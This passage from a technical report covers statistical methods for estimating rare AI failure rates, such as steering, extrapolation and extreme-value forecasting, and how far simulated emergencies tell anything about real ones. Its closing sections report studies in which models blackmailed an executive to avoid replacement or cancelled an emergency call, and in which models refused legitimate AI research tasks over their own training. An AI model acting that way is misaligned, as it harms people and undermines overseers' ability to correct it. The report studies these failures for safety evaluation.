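Suppose the agent can also fail in this emergency by sending the right order to the wrong substation, and does so in nine answers out of 100,000. Its true failure rate is then 10⁻⁴, twice the allowance of 5×10⁻⁵ per emergency. If the altered copy never makes the substation mistake, the estimate is still 10⁻⁵, which is within the allowance. Nothing in the samples reveals the underestimate, because the copy fails often, the weights are all equal and repeated estimates agree.

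This problem is called *under-coverage*. The estimate is right on average if the copy has any chance of making the substation mistake, but the estimate from a single batch can still be far off. If the copy made the mistake once in a million answers, each such answer would have a weight of 90. Only about one batch in 10,000 would contain one, and the agent's estimated failure rate from that batch would be roughly 90%. Nearly all the other batches would still give an estimate of about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues warn that we cannot certify coverage from the observed weights, since the outputs with the largest weights are the least likely to be sampled.

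Reichherzer and colleagues found under-coverage in real models. For one programming task, direct sampling produced 21 failures, a rate of 1.2×10⁻⁴. None of these faulty programs appeared among the proposal model's failures, and two importance-sampling estimates were about 60 and 80 times too low. The estimates' 95% intervals were also far from the true rate, because an interval calculated from a batch cannot account for failures missing from that batch.

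A separate test on 35 failure rates used gradually more extreme proposal models. At one setting, the typical estimate was still within a factor of 1.33 of the direct count, but one estimate was 283 times too low. Its batch was missing one output that had supplied 99.1% of the estimate at a milder setting.

A moderately sized direct sample offers some protection against an estimate that is too low. In the grid example, 30,000 answers from the unaltered agent would contain about three failures, ten times as many as the estimate predicts. But if those answers contain no failures, they only rule out a rate above about one in 10,000. Below that rate, trusting the estimate requires some reason to think that the proposal model reaches every important kind of failure.

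### Building the proposal model

Angell and colleagues steer the tested model by shifting its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, in a direction associated with harmful answers. Stronger steering produces more failures, but these failures are less typical of the tested model, so the weights become more uneven. To limit this, they mix in some of the tested model's token probabilities and can switch back to that model after a set number of tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

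For most requests, 1,000 samples from the steered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate a rate of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions. The reduction was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

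These comparisons provide little evidence about failure rates below 10⁻⁴, because at that rate 10,000 direct samples contain only one failure on average. Even ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in a thousand. The researchers also had to leave out requests for which direct sampling found no failure. Yet for one request, the method estimated a failure probability of 5×10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The zero shows only that the samples contained no harmful answer, and checking the Phi-4 estimate directly would take hundreds of billions of samples to find even one.

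Steering requires examples of the behaviour, both to find the direction and to choose the settings. *Iterative unalignment*, Yang and colleagues' method, needs no examples of the failure. It trains a copy of the model to increase a stand-in signal, which can rise long before the failure appears. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model, and training increases the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

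The stand-in signal can be too broad without doing much harm. If it also favours delete commands that fail for lack of permission, testers waste some samples. But if the data can be lost without a delete command, the copy may hardly ever produce that failure, leaving it under-covered.

The researchers tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion, choosing events whose probability they could calculate without having to observe them. Most of these events were a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. The model assigns that token a probability at every step. Adding up those probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the totals over ordinary outputs, gives the true rate.

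For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs, about 1,100 samples put 95% of the estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Direct sampling would have needed 92 million samples and more than 800 times as much computing as the method used, including the computing to train the copy. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still support the claim that the true probability is below a limit, provided the estimate is more than ten times lower than that limit.

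These are the lowest rates any of these methods has been able to check, but the events were easy in one respect, because the signal pointed directly to the token. Events that required three tokens in any order were harder, because the copy had to cover every order. The saving was only 11-fold for the rarest of these events, and for more common ones the training took more computation than it saved. A good signal would also be much harder to find for "an unsafe switching plan" than for a single token.

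### Extending a trend from a less safe model

*Logit-path extrapolation* blends the token probabilities of the tested model with those of a less safe variant, such as the version from before the developer trained the failure out. Testers measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, plot the logarithm of the rate against the blend, fit a straight line and extend it to the tested model. Reichherzer and colleagues tried this on the secret-code task with four blends and 4,096 answers, about 87 times fewer than direct measurement took. The estimate was within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, and they attributed this accuracy partly to luck.

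Their own method, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* (ALE), published in October 2026, needs only one batch of judged outputs. It starts from the change that training made to each token's probability, and reverses it:

log-probability of a token = log-probability before training + α · (log-probability before − log-probability after), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the model before that training. Values above 0 go past the earlier model, and failures become even more common. To decide where to test for failures, ALE measures how far the outputs drift from the earlier model's as α rises, which does not require a judge. It then chooses a value of α at which failures are frequent but the line is probably still straight.

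A batch of outputs at that point gives both the failure rate and the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing outputs, so its proportional change as α moves is the average proportional change in those probabilities. ALE can calculate this average from the token probabilities of the failures in the batch. In the secret-code example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α = 4.5, which is 5.5 steps from the trained model. If the slope were 1.6 per step, the trained model's failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−8.8), or about 1.8×10⁻⁵. A 10% error in the slope would change that answer by a factor of 2.4, so a long extrapolation needs an accurate slope.

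The researchers compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. For the shorter programs, judging the same number of directly sampled outputs would have found no failures for 30 of 49 rates. When the researchers moved the point of measurement one step further from the trained model, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three.

ALE also calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same batch as a cross-check. Importance sampling tended to be more accurate when failures took only one form. When they took several forms and the batch missed some, extending the line usually did better, although it also depends on which failures the batch contains. In the task where importance sampling was 60 to 80 times too low, ALE's main estimate was 31% too high. But for the rarest failure in the longer programs, which occurred at a rate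 of 8×10⁻⁵, the main estimate was eight times too low.

The direct count for that rarest failure was eight programs, all of which read the file safely but failed the security test because they did not handle one type of error. At such low rates, testers can end up measuring only the judge's quirks, and a better sampling method will measure those quirks more precisely.

### Redirecting effort within the original model

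The remaining two methods do not need an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, borrow a technique from molecular simulation. The tested model generates many outputs at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies those in the groups that seem more likely to fail, and thins out crowded groups. Copies share the weight of the original output, so each group's total weight stays the same.

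Suppose that 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01 and that two of them look dangerous. The method could replace those two with 50 copies weighted 0.0004 each, and reduce the other 98 to 50 answers weighted 0.0196 each. If five of the dangerous copies end in failure and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. The estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it very noisy.

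The gains so far are modest. For one children's-story opening, about a million direct samples from a very small model gave a toxic-ending rate of 1.24×10⁻⁵. Over 40 runs of about 14,000 samples each, one of the better versions of the method gave an average of 1.29×10⁻⁵, but the standard deviation was 2.0×10⁻⁵, larger than the rate. That version, which grouped the early text by the model's internal activations, was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. When the researchers used only a toxicity score, the method was less efficient than direct sampling, probably because the first few words of a story are seldom enough to predict its ending.

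On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, the estimates in three categories were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for steered proposals. A more distinctive advantage is that the samples can be reused when the definition of failure changes. After the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, one version of the method used the old samples to estimate the new rate to within about 1%. Reused samples from a steered model gave an estimate 58% too low, because its samples were concentrated on the old kind of failure. Reuse matters because safety rules change, and repeating the tests each time an operator adds a forbidden action could take months.

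Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take their method from statistical physics. They start with a complete output, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring outputs that score higher on some graded measure. Repeating this many times produces increasingly unusual outputs. The researchers do this with several strengths of preference, then calculate how much each one distorted the results and combine them into one estimate of the original distribution.

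They tested the method on a tiny story-writing model by estimating how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, the method could estimate rates orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number of tokens. One hard-to-read story was about a friend named "Trurururu", followed by more than fifty further repetitions of "ru". Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates for the rarest outputs by nearly 100%, so those estimates are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their token events, it recorded none with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. Because the method changes outputs a little at a time, it may never reach a kind of failure very different from those it has already found.

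| Method | Access needed | Lowest rate checked | Savings over direct sampling | Known ways of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals | Model weights and examples of the behaviour | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Missed kinds of failure, uneven weights |
| Iterative unalignment | Model weights and a stand-in signal | 10⁻⁹, by calculation instead of counting | Over 800 times less computing for single-token events below 10⁻⁷ | A signal that misses some routes to failure, training costs for common events |
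| Logit-path extrapolation | Token probabilities from the model and a less safe variant | A few in 100,000 | About 87 times fewer samples in one example | A line that bends, missed kinds of failure |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Token probabilities from before and after training | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 judged outputs in place of up to hundreds of thousands | Measuring too far from the trained model, errors in the slope |
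| Weighted ensembles | Ability to continue partial outputs, and internal activations for best results | About 10⁻⁵ | About 2 times in one of the better versions | Poor grouping, large differences between runs |
| Statistical physics | Ability to continue partial outputs, and a graded score | Only rates common enough to appear in 4.2 million direct samples | Reaches rates orders of magnitude lower for the same number of tokens | Slow convergence, isolated kinds of failure |

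### From short answers to long agent runs

All these results come from small open models and mostly from short outputs. The code in the ALE tests was at most 160 tokens long, the stories about 100 and the token events 50. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. An agent in a grid emergency might call its model 200 times, and each call could produce hundreds of tokens of reasoning, tool commands and messages.

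If these methods worked on such runs, they would save a lot of time. Suppose testers want to show at 95% confidence that the agent meets its limit of 5×10⁻⁵ in each of 600 simulated scenarios. Direct sampling takes 60,000 clean runs per scenario, or 36 million runs. At ten minutes a run, a hundred copies of the agent would need almost seven years. A method that needed only 1,000 runs per scenario would take six weeks.

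In principle, importance sampling extends to long runs. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with a simulated user, where the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights for each of the model's turns. A grid simulator could take the user's place. Its probabilities cancel out of the weight because it responds to a given command in the same way whichever model sent it. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning also counts towards the weight.

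A weight is the product of every token's ratio of m to q, so random deviations in the ratios compound. If each ratio randomly differs from 1 by about 1%, the weight typically differs from 1 by about 7% over 50 tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, which is 200 calls of 500 tokens each, it differs by a factor of about 24, and the number of samples needed rises by a factor of tens of thousands. Real ratios differ from 1 by much more than 1% wherever the alteration has an effect.

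One way to avoid this is to alter the model only at the few decisions that matter and use the original everywhere else, where each ratio is exactly 1. Switching back to the original after the first few tokens does this for short answers. In a long run, though, testers would have to know in advance which decisions matter, and a wrong guess would again cause under-coverage. Weighted ensembles avoid the product of ratios because they sample only from the original model. Testers would need to copy the whole simulated grid along with each partial run, which is possible in software, and identify early which runs are likely to end in failure.

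Most of these methods require a model's weights or full token probabilities, which an operator that rents the model over the internet usually cannot see. The developer, or an auditor with the developer's permission, would have to run them. An operator could still use direct sampling, and could use the statistical-physics method and the less efficient kind of weighted ensemble if the service lets users continue a partial answer. The sampling itself would use little of a large developer's computing capacity. Dorman and colleagues calculate that repeating their analysis on Google's Gemini would take about one second of the company's total worldwide processing.

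## Can a small test set predict the worst prompts in a large deployment?

Sampling many answers to one prompt shows how dangerous that prompt is, but an operator also needs to know about prompts that nobody has written yet. If the grid operator tests its agent on 1,000 routine requests and then gives it a million a year, the most dangerous request of the year will almost certainly be one it didn't test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the trend among the tested requests to predict how dangerous such a request will be.

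Their method uses the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, which is informative even when no output fails. Testers convert each p to a score that rises as p rises:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They rank the prompts by score and keep the ten highest. In a set of 1,000, the top score is roughly the level that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. The testers then fit a straight line to these ten points:

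ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = a · ψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 100,000, say, would exceed.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from short records. The largest values in big samples follow one of three shapes for many kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, where the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises.

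Suppose the agent's chance of writing an unsafe switching order is 10⁻⁴ on the most dangerous of 1,000 logged requests and 10⁻⁶ on the tenth most dangerous. To keep the arithmetic short, we draw the line through only those two points.

| How rare the request is | −ln p | Score ψ | Chance of an unsafe order, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
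| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The score rises by 0.405 with each tenfold step in rarity, which multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. A straight line through ln p would go from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² to 1, and then to an impossible probability of 100.

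The forecast adds up to about 1.3 unsafe orders over a year's million requests, while the limit is one in 10,000 years. More than nine-tenths of the forecast risk comes from requests rarer than one in 1,000. If the testers had run each of their 1,000 requests once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed deployments small enough to measure in full. Using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. They measured how likely each prompt was to make each of four Anthropic models produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among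 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The forecasts' average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so those off by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of these errors concerned probabilities too small to matter much. Larger test sets reduced the average error, from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

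In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. In some cases, no test prompt produced the keyword more than half the time, but a later prompt did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that no attacker had asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model for a job. The method forecast how likely the model was to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under the worst system prompt, and its forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. This is encouraging for an operator worried about ordinary requests, although choosing between two written options is much simpler than running a power grid.

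### Why the forecasts are usually too high, and when they are too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the forecast error into parts:

forecast − true highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

Apart from a scaling factor, the rank term depends only on how many points the line uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test set. It is positive on average for almost any practical choice of these, including ten points and a deployment 100 times larger than the test set. One reason is that the forecast divides by the fitted slope, so a line that is slightly too shallow raises the forecast more than an equally oversteep line lowers it. The curvature term raises the forecast further if high scores thin out faster than a straight line implies, and lowers it if they thin out more slowly.

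The occupancy term appears when the deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one routine request in 10,000 concerns an old substation whose diagrams number the switches differently, and the agent often gets these requests wrong. A test set of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a year's work includes about a hundred. If the test set contains none, all ten points on the line come from ordinary requests, and even a perfect fit provides no information about the substation.

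Under-prediction also happens with prompts that real people wrote. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with a word from a blocklist. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven open models they evaluated, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. So an assessor cannot treat the usual upward bias as a safety margin.

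To solve this, they train the model until forecasts about it become accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. About one prompt in 300 was an attack optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, mainly because the researchers blocked any training signal that would have raised a prompt's risk.

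When they left that restriction out, the squared error still fell, from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The model had become easier to predict by becoming worse, so a regulator that rewarded accurate forecasts would also have to check the failure rate.

### Estimating the chance of failure without finding one

Extending a line works only if some test prompts already have a measurable chance of failure. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, began studying cases where nobody can find a failing input. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* motivates this work by noting that the space of possible inputs may be too large to search thoroughly. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

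Wu and Hilton (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024) turned this into a well-defined task called *low-probability estimation*. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input from a formally specified distribution leads a given model to produce an output with a property that a program can check. The model always picks its most probable token, so only the input is random, whereas Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and sample the output.

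Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a simple example of estimating the chance of something without ever producing it. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Finding an input that gives one particular string is computationally infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, the probability of getting that string is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

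Wu and Hilton tried similar reasoning on language models. They recorded a model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They treated the parts as independent and paired every first part with every second part, so that n records gave n² artificial ones. With 65,000 records this makes over four billion combinations, which can include events too rare to appear in the original records. They estimated the probability of a target token as the share of combinations that would make the model output it.

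They compared this method, which needs no failing input, with importance sampling over inputs, which has to find prompts that produce the token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computing as 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find anything. Importance sampling gave the better estimates in this first trial. The setting was very simple. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and an operator worried about a single output token could just block it.

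In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applied *multilevel splitting* to the same models. This technique breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion might be the last of nine stages, each with about a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the stage before.

Their version samples artificial activations from a distribution fitted to the real ones, and scores each by how close the target token comes to being the model's first choice. It discards the activations that score below a cut-off and copies the rest. It then moves each copy at random to nearby activations that still score above the cut-off. It repeats this with rising cut-offs until the target token is the first choice, and multiplies together the shares of activations kept at each stage.

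Parulekar and Liu also changed how the estimates are judged. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities before scoring them. An assessor couldn't do that in practice, because the true probability is what they are trying to find.

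The replacement is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest best estimate. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

penalty = ∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α controls how much more heavily the penalty weighs underestimates than overestimates. If we ignore ε and scale for the size of q, a tenfold error in either direction gives a penalty of about 3.0 when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

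The choice of α changed which method performed best. At 1.5, splitting beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At 2, recombination did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. Someone licensing a control-room agent should care more about underestimates than overestimates, and might sensibly prefer recombination even though it is less accurate. But it is not guaranteed to overestimate on a larger model or a more complicated failure. Splitting sometimes gave estimates that were far too low because the fitted distribution did not match the extremes of the real activations.

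### Using the structure of real prompts

Real requests have much more structure than random strings of tokens, and failures can cluster around particular features of it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took templates for school arithmetic problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three fairly small models each answered by majority vote over repeated attempts. Often a single value accounted for most of the failures. On a problem about coloured balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. On another template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had trouble when an area was 35, and repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

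The researchers used this clustering to reduce computation with the *cross-entropy method*. They first sampled all versions equally, noted which values occurred in the failures, sampled those values more often and repeated the process. They then used importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for equally tight bounds. On one template, they estimated a failure rate of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reporting both models' benchmark scores as "over 99.9%" would hide this difference.

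"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, but those two rates correspond to only about 99.97% and 99.94%. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures to measure, and those are the ones most likely to reach five nines. The method also can't adjust its sampling until it has found a failure. If the agent mishandles one rare combination of a line outage and a maintenance order, and the early samples don't include it, the sampling stays uniform.

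In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance per turn of conversation that a model breaks its safety policy when a chosen fraction of users are adversarial. They use a form of multilevel splitting, which requires a measure of how close a conversation is to failure. On images of handwritten digits, where they could check their estimates against direct sampling, learning that measure from examples gave errors 400 to 500 times smaller than designing it by hand.

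For conversations, they feed the text to Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to flag unsafe content, and use labelled examples to define a region of its internal activations near known failures. Being in that region is not the same as failing, so they correct the result:

chance of failure = chance of entering the region × precision / recall

Precision is the share of cases in the region that are failures, and recall is the share of all failures that fall in the region. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values had margins of error averaging 27.9%, so the comparison cannot show that the method is accurate to within a few per cent. For a different style of attack, the difference was 2.93%, but only after the researchers recalculated precision and recall using labelled examples of that attack.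 An operator facing a new kind of attack would not have such examples.

SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee that the true probability is not far below its estimate, but an authority issuing a safety certificate needs to know that the true probability is below some limit. If the estimates at each stage do not run high on average, then at 95% confidence the final estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. An estimate of one in a million would therefore show only that the true probability is at least one in 20 million.

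### What a forecast could support in a certificate

These estimates all depend on the distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this by taking test prompts from the mildest kind of attack in the password game and deployment prompts from the other kinds. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training the model on the same mismatch made the forecasts accurate again, but that requires samples of the deployment prompts.

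They also prove that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. So even if an operator shows that its test set closely resembles its logs, the test set may not predict the deployment's worst cases.

The grid agent's limit on routine errors would also require a much longer extrapolation than anyone has checked. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic error were only 10⁻²⁰ on the most dangerous of 1,000 test requests and 10⁻³⁰ on the tenth most dangerous. Extending a line through those points gives an average chance of about 1.4×10⁻¹⁰ per request, still slightly over the limit of 10⁻¹⁰. About two-thirds of that average comes from requests that occur between once in ten million and once in a billion. A test set of 1,000 would have to predict the risk from requests up to a million times rarer than any it could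 be expected to contain, while Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold.

A forecast is better suited to stopping a deployment than to approving one. The forecast of 1.7% in the first example would be a good reason to keep the agent out of the control room even if it had passed every test, and a false alarm would only delay the deployment. A low forecast is weaker evidence, since a test set that lacks the dangerous kind of request also produces one. The published method also gives no confidence bound and is occasionally wrong by a factor of a thousand, so it is hard to choose a margin that is both safe and useful.

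An authority could still use forecasts to control how fast an agent's use expands. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecasting how much longer the risk will stay low. The grid operator might use 1,000 logged requests to forecast the worst of the next 100,000, while staff approve every order. It would then compare the forecast with what happened and fit a new line to the larger set. The certificate would cover a stated number of requests from a stated source, and would lapse if the operator changed the model or gave it new work. If the forecasts were repeatedly too low, the operator would learn, while staff were still checking the orders, that its test sets were missing something.

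None of this applies to emergencies. With only twenty emergencies in a decade, the ten highest scores would be half the data rather than its extreme end. Testers could generate thousands of simulated emergencies and fit a line to those, but that would only forecast the worst emergency the simulator is likely to produce.

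## Do simulated emergencies show what a model would do in real ones?

The grid agent's limit of 5×10⁻⁵ requires 60,000 simulated emergencies, which a hundred copies of the agent can run in just over four days. But a clean result applies to real emergencies only if they resemble the simulated ones and the agent behaves as it did in the simulator, and both conditions are hard to check.

Nobody knows the mix of future emergencies, but testers can partly compensate with more runs. Suppose they list thirty kinds of emergency and simulate 2,000 of each. If all the real emergencies of the next decade were of one kind, only 2,000 of the tests would be relevant, and the bound would be 1.5×10⁻³, thirty times the limit. Running 60,000 of each kind would meet the limit for any mix of the listed kinds, but would not cover kinds missing from the list. It would take 1.8 million runs, or about four months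 for the hundred copies.

Variants of one script are not independent tests either, though they may add some information. Survey statisticians estimate how much with a rule of thumb:

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

Here n is the total number of runs, m the number of variants of each script, and ρ the correlation between the results of two variants of the same script. With 600 scripts, 100 variants of each and a correlation of only 0.1, the 60,000 runs give about as much information as 5,500 independent runs. The bound is 5.5×10⁻⁴, eleven times the limit. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a record without failures, because the results do not vary. They would have to estimate it from smaller and more common mistakes, and assume that catastrophic ones cluster in the same way.

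### What the crisis games measured

The best-known simulations of language models in a crisis concern nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

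News reports of the study focused on the figure of 95%. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens with models launching nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, but a few lines later gives 95% as the share of games with "nuclear signalling", which means alerts, threats and demonstrations. Payne reports 95% for two separate but compatible results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21.

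In the simulations, a model reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An evaluator who judged only outcomes would count all three as the model's failures, even though a model chose all-out war only once. Anyone who simulates grid emergencies with random equipment faults must also decide whether to judge a model by outcomes or by its decisions.

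The games are more informative about how behaviour depends on circumstances. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. Its overall rate of 64% therefore depends heavily on how many of each type Payne included. The same behaviour would give an overall rate of 25% if nine crises in ten were open-ended, and 92% if nine in ten had deadlines. The counts are also small, and one case in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 64%, even if the six games were independent.

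Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios could explain part of the change. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have given a badly misleading picture of its behaviour. Grid emergencies always have deadlines, so a simulation that pauses while the agent works would leave out time pressure, which may matter a great deal.

The three models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. This matters because models might advise people in a crisis. But the games had winners and losers, the states were fictional, and Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The study gives no basis for estimating how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

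*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations of conventional conflicts in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions over many turns. All three models selected civilian targets, which international humanitarian law forbids, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

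The models also accepted more civilian harm as the conflicts went on. The average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after the first few decisions would have made the models look more careful than they were. This is another reason to run each simulated grid emergency until the grid is stable.

Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the rates, because the models faced the same kinds of crisis. But even a ranking can depend on the scenarios. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of Payne's open-ended games but lost to it in all three games with deadlines.

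### Tests that tempt a model to misbehave

An agent can also fail by knowingly choosing a harmful action. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving them access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the call for help.

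Each blackmail rate comes from 100 runs, enough to measure it quite well. If the model blackmails in 96 of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 99%. But each rate is the elicitation probability for one invented situation, which the researchers built to leave the model few other ways of reaching its goal.

The experiment cannot show how often such a situation arises in real use. Blackmail would be extremely rare even at a failure rate of 96% if the situation arose in one deployment in ten million, but a rate of 1% would be alarming if it arose every week. The experiment does show that ordinary safety training had not removed the behaviour from these models.

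*Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests for a different kind of misbehaviour, the sabotage of research. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where some of their tasks would have helped to restrict the behaviour or independence of future models. None of the models sabotaged the work, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the tasks because of concerns about the direction of the research or their part in their own training.

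Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what the model is used for. A research assistant that declines a task causes a delay, but a grid agent that declines to issue a switching order while voltages are rising may cause a blackout. The judge for emergency tests would therefore have to count unjustified refusals as failures.

AISI also checked how realistic its tests were. Its researchers took summaries of real programming tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude and ran them in the simulated company. Models could not reliably distinguish the results from records of the real work. They could still distinguish alignment tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves were recognisable as tests even though the simulated surroundings were convincing.

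A grid operator would probably have the same experience. Its testers can copy real alarm formats, staff habits and measurement noise, but they cannot make an emergency look like an ordinary day.

### Is staged behaviour evidence?

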